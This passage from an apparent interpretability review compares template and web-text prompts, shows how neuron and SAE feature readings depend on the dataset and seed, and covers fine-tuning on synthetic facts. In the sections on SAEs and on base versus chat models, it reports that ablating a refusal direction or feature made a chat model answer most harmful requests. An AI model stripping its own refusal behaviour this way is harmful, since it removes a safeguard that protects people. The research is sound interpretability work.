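The comparisons so far have mostly been between models trained on different data. Researchers can also take one trained model and change only its inputs. If a head then seems to do one job on template prompts and another on web text, the difference must come from the inputs or the analysis, because the weights are the same.

Prompts from one template line up word for word, so researchers can change a single name and attribute any difference in the output to that change. They can also average a head's output across prompts at a given position, such as the second name. Each prompt has one known answer, usually a single token, which is easy to score. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives similar reasons for using the task described below.

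Researchers using template prompts can easily miss whatever stays constant across them, such as the grammar or the fact that the answer is always a name.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". The researchers wrote 15 templates and filled them with common first names, places and objects.

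They scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, probably because it requires the right name to beat every other token, not just the other name.

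A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occur twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that together do something close to this. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, "John".

| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position |
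| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went", which also reveals the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy "Mary" if a researcher ablates the name movers |
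| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |

To find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with those from altered prompts. The resulting logit difference was close to

2.31p + 0.99t,

where p is 1 if the heads signal the original position of the first "John" and −1 if they signal the position of "Mary" instead. The value of t is 1 for the original repeated name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for "Mary". The heads therefore rely more on where the repeated name first appeared than on which name it was.

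The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the output using a method they call path patching. They ran the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, which has no repetition and so no obvious answer. They then replaced what one head passes to one destination in the first run with what it passes in the second. If the logit difference changed substantially, they counted the connection as important. They first found the name movers, then the heads that control the name movers' attention, and so on.

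Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by ablating every head outside it, and the remaining heads kept 87% of the original logit difference. Ablating the three name movers in the full model lowered the difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated. The circuit also failed a stricter test of completeness. Removing the same heads from a complete circuit and from the full model should have similar effects, but a search found sets of heads for which the two results differed by up to 3.09. The tests also left the feed-forward networks intact, and the model could not do the task without them. The 26 heads in the circuit are therefore a substantial part of the mechanism, but not all of it.

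The backup heads may not be truly redundant either. Wang and colleagues note that components are more likely to look redundant when a study covers only a small part of what a model was trained to do. Before the ablation, some of the eight backup heads behaved differently from the name movers, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

### What the ablation average leaves in place

Replacing a head's output with an average removes only the information that varies across the averaged prompts. Every original prompt repeats a name, so an average over those prompts would still contain the information that a name was repeated, and later heads could use it. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over the prompts with three unrelated names.

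The table shows how this would work for a head that carries three pieces of information: a name should come next, a name has occurred twice, and that name is "John".

| Inputs used for the average | Information the average keeps | Information the ablation removes |
|---|---|---|
| Original templates | A name comes next; a name occurred twice | The repeated name is "John" |
| Templates with three different names | A name comes next | A name occurred twice; it is "John" |
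| Web text | None of the three | All three |

The table is simplified, since an average over web text would still contain a faint trace of all three, but it shows that the three ablations measure different things. A researcher studying how GPT-2 chooses between the two names needs to keep the information that a name comes next, while one measuring everything the head contributes to predicting ordinary text should remove that information too.

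The choice of score also affects how important a head looks. If a head raises the logits of all names equally, replacing its output with the web-text average could greatly reduce the probability of "Mary" without directly changing the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

### Prompts that break the rule

The rule of discarding repeated names should fail when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the prompt, and the model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

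In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) examined what happens inside the model on prompts that mention "Mary" two or three times and "John" twice. The table gives the average logit differences. The extended circuits add connections to the original one.

| | "Mary" once | "Mary" twice | "Mary" three times |
|---|---|---|---|
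| Full model | 3.48 | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| Original circuit | 3.12 | 2.72 | 3.17 |
| Extended circuit | – | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| Connections in the best circuit | 110 | 120 | 130 |

The original circuit did better than the full model on both new kinds of prompt, although the rule it was supposed to implement should have failed on them. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has connections to the heads that detect repetition. The ablation replaces the signals from all other words with averages, so these heads get no information that "Mary" also occurs twice. They always mark "John" as the name to avoid, which happens to be correct. In the full model, one S-inhibition head split its attention about equally between the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary".

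Restoring 10 connections from the second "Mary" brought the circuit much closer to the full model. For prompts with three mentions of "Mary", the best circuit needed 20 extra connections, 10 from each repetition. The circuit still used all 26 heads, and a search of the other heads found no new name movers.

This is good evidence that the heads handle repeated names more generally than the original prompts showed. The three-step rule is less well supported. The model did better when "Mary" came before "John", although the rule doesn't mention name order. Nainani and colleagues linked this difference to a previous-token head that attends more to whichever name comes first. The extended circuits also account for less than 80% of the model's preference, and the new prompts are still templates with an extra sentence or two.

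### One head on web text

The circuit's negative name movers are strange because they lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that they might help the model hedge and avoid large losses when it is wrong. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on OpenWebText, a public recreation of the web text GPT-2 was trained on.

They found that the head mainly does something they call copy suppression:

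1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations such as "war" more likely.

The weights support this description. McDougall and colleagues calculated the effect of attending to each token in the vocabulary, and for 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten most suppressed. They also calculated which token the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it was that same token.

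To measure how much of the head's effect this explains, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They compared the result with an ablation of the head's whole direct effect on the output:

share explained = 1 − (change with copy suppression kept ÷ change with the head ablated).

The "change" is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities move from their original values. By this measure, copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect on web text.

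The share depends on how it is measured. It is 82% for the average change in loss, but this measure allows increases at some positions to cancel decreases at others. It is only 45% for the average size of the change, ignoring direction. The test is also lenient, because the same procedure preserved over half the effect of many heads that do something else. A stricter version, in which attention depended only on which tokens the model was already predicting, recovered 25%, or 61% after the researchers added related words and fitted adjustments for each token. Copy suppression is probably the head's main function, but 76.9% is not a precise estimate of how much of its behaviour researchers understand.

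The web-text account also explains what head 10.7 does on the templates. The name movers predict "Mary", and "Mary" has appeared earlier, so head 10.7 suppresses it. Ablating the name movers leaves the head with less to suppress, which partly makes up for the loss. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation by later heads to the two negative name movers. The template study therefore described the head's effect correctly, but the name "negative name mover" suggests a much narrower role than the head has.

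A hypothetical example shows how templates can give the wrong impression of a head's importance. Suppose a head lowers the loss by 2.0 units at template-like positions, which make up 0.1% of text, and by 0.1 units at another 5% of positions. Its average effect is

0.001 × 2.0 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.002 + 0.005 = 0.007.

The template role accounts for 0.002 of this, or under a third, although the head's effect is 20 times as large at each template-like position. A researcher who used only template prompts would miss the role that accounts for most of the head's effect.

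Head 10.7 is a more extreme case because it works against the right answer on the templates but lowers the model's average loss on web text. McDougall and colleagues found that even on web text, the head harmed predictions at almost as many positions as it helped.

### How the competing heads develop

*Copy Suppression* left open why such heads form. One suggestion was that early heads learn to copy words too readily and suppressing heads form later to correct this. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested versions of the Pythia models saved at different stages of training on the task with two names, and found a similar sequence.

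For a period early in training, the models gave "John", the wrong name, a higher probability than the correct one. The model with 160 million parameters did worst after 2,000 steps, when it gave the correct name the higher probability in only 31.7% of prompts. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout this period. Sentences like these prompts are rare, so a model can get worse at them while improving overall.

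Dahiya and Blondin found a set of heads that copied the repeated name at this stage. Replacing the heads' outputs with their average on prompts without a repeated name improved the logit difference. Changing only the name that these heads read at the first "John" made them promote the new name instead, so they were copying the name and not just reacting to repetition.

The head that later suppresses "John" the most was barely active at the worst point. In the smallest model, it gave the second "John" 0.9% of its attention at that point, 85% a thousand steps later and 93% at the end of training. When Dahiya and Blondin copied this head's final weights into the early model and changed nothing else, the model scored the right name higher than the wrong one on average at all three sizes.

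| Model size (parameters) | 160 million | 410 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference at the worst point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| Change after averaging the copying heads | +0.80 | +0.29 | +0.38 |
| Logit difference with the transplanted head | +0.85 | +1.88 | +0.98 |
| Share of the gap to the final model closed | 35% | 68% | 41% |

The effects measured for the two kinds of head are not on the same scale because Dahiya and Blondin averaged outputs differently for each. For the copying heads, they averaged at the final position only. To measure the suppressing head's importance in the final model, they averaged over all positions in prompts from similar templates, which also removes information about the head's position in the sentence. But copying still came first when they applied the same intervention to a set of copying heads and a set of suppressing heads in the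 160-million-parameter model.

The link to head 10.7 is also uncertain, because that head makes the right name less likely in GPT-2, whereas the Pythia heads make the wrong name less likely. Both might suppress whatever earlier heads are copying, but Dahiya and Blondin did not test the Pythia heads on ordinary text. They did find the early preference for the wrong name in 34 hand-written prompts with more varied grammar, where the three models chose the right name only 3% to 15% of the time.

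The forced choice between two names also shows only part of the early model's behavior. At the worst point, the smallest model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary", but its most probable next token was neither name in 98.7% of prompts.

Dahiya and Blondin cannot say why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may become useful only once the model copies too much, or the training data may determine the order. They suggest changing the data, or intervening during training to alter how copying develops, and checking how this affects suppression.

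### Measuring how much a circuit changes

Nainani and colleagues asked whether the same heads and connections belonged to each circuit. But a circuit can keep the same parts while their importance changes. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes a measure that takes this into account. For each connection e, it defines

c(e) = average of [score without e − score with e]

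over the examples of a task, where the score measures the model's performance. Ranking all the connections by c(e) gives one list per task. The correlation between two lists shows how similar the circuits are, and a model's circuit is stable if the average correlation between subtasks is high.

Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, a language model with two billion parameters and over 79,000 connections by this count. The 64 subtasks covered every pairing of digit lengths, with one to eight digits in each number. With a correlation cut-off of 0.6, they formed about five groups. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from those with a longer second number, although addition gives the same answer in either order. Swapping the order also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

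The number of groups depends heavily on the cut-off. At 0.4 there is only one group, and near 1 almost every subtask forms its own group. The model therefore uses overlapping parts for all these sums but gives them different weight. This is compatible with Nainani and colleagues' finding that all 26 heads remained in use, since a count of shared heads would not reveal a change in weight.

The correlation treats all 79,000 connections equally, so small random changes among thousands of unimportant ones could hide agreement among the few that matter. Sun also took each subtask's replacement activations from that same subtask, so some of the difference between two circuits may come from different ablation baselines and not from a different way of adding. Even so, the groups correspond to differences in accuracy, which the measure did not use. Researchers could apply the same measure to template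 prompts and similar sentences from web text if they kept the ablation baseline the same.

### Is a narrow set of prompts a fair test?

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to study a large model on such narrow inputs. Wang and colleagues defend the practice by comparing it to biology, where detailed work on one species often leads to discoveries about others. Their study found backup heads and heads that oppose the right answer, and both turned out to matter beyond this task. It is also unclear which inputs count as narrow. Researchers usually use repeated sequences to identify induction heads, and these are also a special kind of input, though repetition is far more common in ordinary text than sentences about two people and a gift.

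Critics worry that a narrow study may mislead as well as be incomplete. A large language model probably represents many more features than it has neurons or heads, so the same components take part in many computations. Template prompts trigger only some of these computations, and an explanation that looks complete on the templates may fail when other inputs trigger the rest. The same concern applies to explanations of neurons and SAE features. This risk is especially serious for safety research, which needs to predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

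Some critics would rather train a small model on the narrow task alone. The templates would then cover everything the model had learned, so its components could not have hidden roles on other text. But researchers would still have to show that a large model uses the same mechanism, which is difficult to show even for mechanisms such as induction heads and gradient descent.

Web text is also a biased standard, because an average over it gives little weight to rare inputs, which may be the ones that matter. If a model behaves dangerously on one request in a million, an explanation of 99% of its average behaviour could leave out the cause. Researchers would need a narrow set of prompts to study that request, but they would still need broader text to find out what else the components do.

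The choice of inputs should therefore depend on the claim being tested. The template experiments support the claim that GPT-2 small uses particular heads to choose between two names in sentences of this kind, but not a general description of what each head does. Researchers needed both kinds of input to understand head 10.7, because template studies raised a puzzle about it and McDougall and colleagues then used web text to explain it.

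## How the reading of a neuron or feature depends on the dataset

Researchers could describe head 10.7 better using web text than templates, but the kind of natural text they choose can also change the description. To interpret a neuron, researchers usually run a corpus through the model, list the passages where the neuron is most active, and look for something they share. Which passages make the list depends on the corpus. Researchers interpret SAE features in much the same way.

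Most studies of this problem compare natural corpora, such as Wikipedia with novels or web pages with chat logs, so they don't directly measure the effect of synthetic data. They suggest that the problem would be worse with synthetic data, because a dataset built from templates is much narrower than any of these corpora.

### One neuron in several corpora

The best-known example comes from BERT, an older Google language model that represents sentences rather than continuing them. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neuron 221 in its final layer. Among Quora questions, the neuron was most active on those about the meaning of particular songs. In Wikipedia passages, it seemed to detect historical events with a date, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In novels, the sentences that activated it most described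 characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and the novels. For each randomly chosen neuron, they listed the ten sentences in a corpus that produced the highest activation. They did the same for random directions (random weighted combinations of all 768 neurons in the layer), and also made lists of ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators then looked for a shared property in each list. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or a random draw.

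| Source of the ten sentences | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. But the study is small. The counts for the separate corpora add up to 25, which suggests that the annotators judged 25 lists from neurons in total, not 25 per corpus. A single list could also contain more than one pattern, so some of a neuron's patterns may come from the same corpus.

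People readily see patterns even in randomly drawn sentences. At least one annotator found a pattern in 52% of the random draws, compared with 88% of the lists from neurons. The gap was much wider when both annotators had to agree, so the patterns in the neurons' lists are mostly real properties of the sentences. But random directions produced patterns just as often as neurons did. A clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that neuron as a unit of meaning.

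### Why the top examples differ

We can picture each sentence as a point on a map, with the neuron's activation measuring how far east the point lies. Quora questions occupy one region, and Wikipedia passages another farther north. The easternmost Quora questions are near one another, and so are the easternmost Wikipedia passages, but the two groups are far apart. Because BERT places similar sentences close together, each group has an obvious theme. That theme describes only one corner of the map. If the easternmost sentences in one dataset are about songs, moving east from somewhere else on the map need not lead to more sentences about songs.

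Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence for both parts of this explanation. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its activations with high accuracy, so the corpora occupy different regions. The distances between the top sentences also looked more like those between close neighbours when the list had a pattern than when it didn't.

Unusual sentences made the problem worse. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, and one question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted without these outliers.

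Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one band to the next. Within a single corpus, this happened for 23% to 30% of word–neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs, so most trends in one corpus did not hold in all the others. But 1.9% is still far more than chance would produce across four corpora, so some of the trends are real.

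They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Pooling the corpora may not be enough. For a given neuron, the top-ten activations from two corpora overlapped in range in only 38% of comparisons. In the rest, every top-ten sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other, so a pooled list could easily leave out one corpus. Listing the top sentences for each corpus separately avoids this.

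*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses a check of this kind. Its prompts came from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each neuron's top prompts came from at least two of those datasets. The check is fairly weak, since both datasets could be collections of formal English. The check would be impossible with prompts built from a single template, where any pattern in the top examples has to be a pattern in the words that fill the template's slots.

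Even within one corpus, the interpretation depends on which examples the researcher looks at. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a language model to describe SAE features, then tests how accurately each description predicts which texts activate the feature. The better way to choose examples varied by feature. For one feature, a description based on the texts that activated it most strongly was 74% accurate, while one based on texts from the whole range of activations was 93% accurate. For a feature about food, the description based on the strongest activations was more accurate, at 89% compared with 54%.

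### SAEs trained on web pages or conversations

An SAE learns its features from a particular corpus, so the choice of data affects which features exist as well as how people describe them.

Researchers tested this on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained one SAE on the Pile and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. The table shows how much of the variance in the model's activations each SAE explained and how many features were active per token.

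| SAE trained on | Variance explained, conversations | Features used, conversations | Variance explained, Pile | Features used, Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81.2% | 57 | 74.2% | 71 |
| Pile | 75.4% | 75 | 80.8% | 63 |

When tested on a kind of text it wasn't trained on, each SAE explained about six or seven percentage points less than the SAE trained on that kind, and it needed more features. This difference is modest, but the SAEs differed much more on one behaviour, refusing harmful requests.

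Earlier work found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls refusal. Researchers calculate it by subtracting the average activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones. It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to approximate this direction better than a single feature from the conversation SAE did.

The difference also affected the model's behaviour. For each SAE, the researchers took the feature closest to the refusal direction and removed its direction from the activations while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. Removing the conversation feature reduced refusals more than removing the Pile feature, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

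The conversation feature was active mainly at the end of harmful requests, while the closest Pile feature responded to harmful words such as "bomb" wherever they appeared. This is probably because the Pile contains much text about harmful things but few harmful requests. The text mattered more than the model, since an SAE for the base model (the version before chat training) trained on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than an SAE for the chat model trained on the Pile.

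The experiment used one small model and trained only one SAE on each dataset. Two SAEs can differ by chance even when they are trained on the same data, so the comparison needs an estimate of the size of that difference.

### Differences caused by the random seed

An SAE begins training with random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched the features in one SAE one-to-one with those in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall.

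Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared between seeds if it was matched to the same counterpart by both encoder and decoder vectors, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. Only 30% of features were shared in an SAE with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in a smaller SAE for Pythia-160M.

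To detect an effect of the data, researchers therefore need at least two seeds for each dataset. A simple measure is

data effect = share matched with the same data and different seeds − share matched with different data and different seeds.

If two SAEs trained on web text with different seeds share 30% of their features, and an SAE trained on web text shares 28% with one trained on conversations, the difference in data accounts for only two percentage points of the 72% mismatch. A researcher who didn't compare seeds might attribute the entire mismatch to the data.

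The size of the seed effect depends on how researchers train the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between seeds in larger SAEs and more after longer training. Many SAEs use TopK, which keeps only the k most active features for each token. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three such SAEs on Pythia-70M for each of three values of k. After a billion tokens, 64% of features appeared in all three SAEs at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256. A data effect measured at one value of k could therefore be impossible to detect at another.

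Researchers may not always have to train several SAEs to find the reliable features. Lim and colleagues used six statistics of a single SAE to predict which features would recur across SAEs, with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a feature's decoder vector lay to its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions recurred most often, although the researchers had expected isolated features to do so.

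A feature that fails to recur is not necessarily noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs, though a match required only similar decoder vectors, and several features could share one. The unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments, and removing them harmed the model's predictions relatively little.

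As a group, however, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every SAE. The SAEs seemed to divide this region in different ways. For example, a direction at equal angles to three perpendicular directions, and lying in the space they span, has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would not match any of them. Researchers who compare individual features across datasets could easily mistake such a difference for a change in what the SAE represents.

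*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) examines how SAE features change when a model is pruned by setting some of its weights to zero. SAEs with different seeds matched on only 1.1% to 3.9% of features, while SAEs for the original and lightly pruned models matched on 50% to 80%. This suggests that changing the seed alters the features far more than light pruning does. The paper takes the gap as evidence that the changes it measures come from pruning. But the gap is hard to interpret because the comparisons used one reference seed, and two SAEs with the same starting weights may match partly for that reason. Keeping the seed fixed is a reasonable way to isolate an effect, but it doesn't show whether the effect would appear with another seed.

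### Good performance without the same features

Two SAEs can perform equally well with different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens of web text. For Gemma-2-2B, reconstructions from SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as those from the 500-million-token SAEs, and reconstructions from the 5-million-token SAEs were only modestly worse. The features needed much more data to stabilize. The table gives the percentage of features that matched one in the 500-million-token SAE by Paulo and Belrose's definition. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK, and ReLU SAEs use a penalty instead of a fixed number of active features.

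| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well on two datasets without finding the same features in both. 100% is not an obvious ceiling for these percentages, because two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens with different seeds would probably learn some different features too. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe have the same position in both SAEs, which would be unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. The match rates may therefore be higher than they would be with new seeds.

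Ghosh and colleagues also compared randomly chosen activations with a set chosen to be as varied as possible. The varied set produced features that were easier for a language model to describe in 79% of comparisons, but it gave worse reconstructions. It contained too many unusually large activations, so its features described a distorted sample of the model's normal activity. Features that are easy to interpret may therefore represent the model's behavior on ordinary text less accurately.

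### Text that the model wrote itself

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs trained on synthetic and natural text. Each language model wrote the synthetic text for its own SAEs without a prompt, usually about 100 million tokens. The researchers argued that web text may contain material a model has not learned to handle, so an SAE trained on it could learn features that do not reflect the model. They trained two SAEs with different seeds on each dataset and measured the share of features that matched between the two.

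For Pythia 2.8B, two SAEs trained from different seeds on the model's own text shared 29% of their features, compared with 13% to 22% for three datasets of instructions and answers. Fluent text from the closely related but smaller Pythia 1.4B gave only 23%. In all five models tested, however, SAEs trained on web text from the Pile shared more features than those trained on the model's own text, usually by one to four percentage points. Each result comes from only one pair of seeds, so differences this small could be due to chance.

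SAEs trained on the model's own text usually did better on other measures. Simple classifiers were more accurate with these SAEs' reconstructions of the activations in 12 of 18 comparisons. The SAEs also had fewer features that were often active on random tokens in five of seven models. Synthetic training data is therefore not always worse for an SAE. But text that a model writes without a prompt is about as broad as synthetic data gets, and Cho and colleagues still suspected that it covered too few kinds of opening. The results are therefore weak evidence about SAEs trained on templates. Agreement was also measured within each dataset, so we can't tell how many features an SAE trained on synthetic text shares with one trained on web text.

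### Features chosen on one dataset and tested on another

Researchers often search an SAE that somebody else has trained for a feature that matches a concept, and the dataset they use for the search also matters. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether the model can answer a question. They searched an SAE with 131,000 features using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset that pairs each question with a passage that may or may not answer it. The best features were about 80% accurate on other SQuAD questions, compared with about 90% for a probe trained directly on the model's activations.

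They then tested the same features on four other datasets. Two contained natural passages with questions, and two were built from templates. One template dataset had sums in which either every letter had a value or one letter did not, and the other asked about the age of a celebrity or an invented person. In a late layer, several features and the probe did well on the sums. On the celebrity questions, only a few features did well and the probe did badly. The features did poorly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about natural passages. Success on a template dataset therefore did not predict success on other natural questions.

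When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they always found a feature with over 80% accuracy, but usually not one that the SQuAD search had selected. Chance cannot explain this accuracy, because if the outputs of all 131,000 features were random, the best feature would be right only about 60% of the time on the smallest dataset, which has 484 examples. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but not clearly on the other datasets.

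Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the usual search method fails to find features that generalise. The model may instead have no single representation of answerability, since a missing number, an unfamiliar name and an irrelevant passage are different reasons for not knowing an answer. Five rewordings of the SQuAD prompt made little difference, so small changes of wording don't explain the failure to generalise. Testing a feature only on paraphrases of one template would therefore have made it look more general than it was.

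### From base models to chat models

Researchers also apply SAEs trained on a base model to the chat model fine-tuned from it. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the effect of the new model from the effect of the new text. They trained SAEs on six base models with 2 billion tokens of general text. When they tested these SAEs on conversations, the unexplained variance rose by about five percentage points. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another two or three. The change of text therefore mattered more than the fine-tuning, which agrees with the Qwen experiment.

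The features remained usable, but different ones became active. Galichin and colleagues gave the base and chat models the same general text and selected the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the models' activations differed most. On these tokens, the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, a ratio of 0.33 means they share 50. Galichin and colleagues call this change in active features "feature drift" and argue that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features are active rather than creating new ones. The ratio covers only the tokens with the largest differences, so drift across ordinary text as a whole is probably smaller.

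Galichin and colleagues studied refusal in the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. For each version, they chose the 64 features whose activity increased most on harmful instructions. Only five features were in both sets. They used each set to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, then removed that approximation from the chat model's activations. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10% with the features chosen in the chat model, but only to about 70% with those chosen in the base model. A description of these features drawn from the base model would therefore have missed most of their role in refusal.

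Some of this drift may come from the inputs. The chat model received the instructions in its usual conversation format, while the base model received plain text, and the researchers measured activations at a different token in each. Giving both models the same instructions in both formats would show whether the features differ more between models than between formats.

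## Pretrained models fine-tuned on synthetic facts and documents

Researchers can also change the model itself, rather than the prompts or the SAE's training text. They take a model pretrained on natural text, fine-tune it on synthetic material, and test whether it uses this material the way it uses what it learned from natural text. Some do this to plant a behaviour, but fine-tuning can also teach the model facts or a skill.

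Fine-tuning a pretrained model on synthetic facts avoids one weakness of small-model experiments, because the model already knows a natural language and many real facts. But it learns the synthetic facts late in training and from a few similar sentences, whereas it learned most real facts from many different documents. If the model uses the two kinds of fact differently, the cause may be how it learned them, not that one kind is invented.

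### Why researchers invent the facts

"Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" is a two-hop question because answering it requires going from the song to John Lennon, then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which the question does not name. A model can write out the bridge entity before it answers, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. If it has to answer immediately, it must find the bridge entity and use it within its activations.

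A correct immediate answer does not show that the model did this. Many web pages mention the song, Lennon and Ono together, so the model may have learned to link the song directly to Ono. It may also guess from part of the question. Nobody can search a whole pretraining corpus thoroughly enough to rule out these shortcuts.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models facts about fictional people. They generated 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 chains, the training data also contained the two-hop question, answered once with written steps and once without, to teach the model to combine facts. For the other 243, the training data contained only the two single facts, in separate documents, and the two-hop question served as the test. Each question and answer appeared in 30 wordings,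 which gives 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training examples.

After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, all released in 2024, had learned the individual facts and could often combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy at combining the facts was no better than chance.

Accuracy could miss a slight preference for the right city, so Balesni and colleagues also compared Llama's and Qwen's loss on the correct answers with their loss on answers shuffled among the test questions. The two losses were nearly equal throughout training, so the models showed no sign of combining the facts.

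The researchers then tried two ways to help the model combine facts. One was to control where the facts were stored, because a model must look up the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. If this were the only obstacle and facts were stored in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck. The researchers forced the right order by training only the lower layers on the first facts and only the layers above them on the second facts. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

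They also added a term to the loss that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at the end of its description. Llama learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and its two-hop accuracy did not improve.

### When the facts appear together

Llama 3 8B did better when both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document. It also answered some two-hop questions without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the relevant facts mixed with facts from ten other chains.

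The distance between the facts mattered less than the content of the text between them. In the same-document experiment, sentences about a couple's height and hobbies hardly affected accuracy. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten other couples reduced it to chance, although the loss remained better than chance.

Training on a shared document may not teach two-hop reasoning. If "Russ" often appears shortly before "Showing", the model can learn to link them directly, just as it might link *Imagine* to Ono. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation. When the facts are in the prompt, the task is easier because the model can attend to both and need not recall either from its weights.

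Even then, success depends on the model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with prompts of seven short sentences. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, linked three other people to them, and asked for a birth year that took two hops to find. Models with up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on up to a trillion tokens of public text, did not reliably beat the one-third accuracy of guessing. Only the largest transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

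### An invented fact joined to a real one

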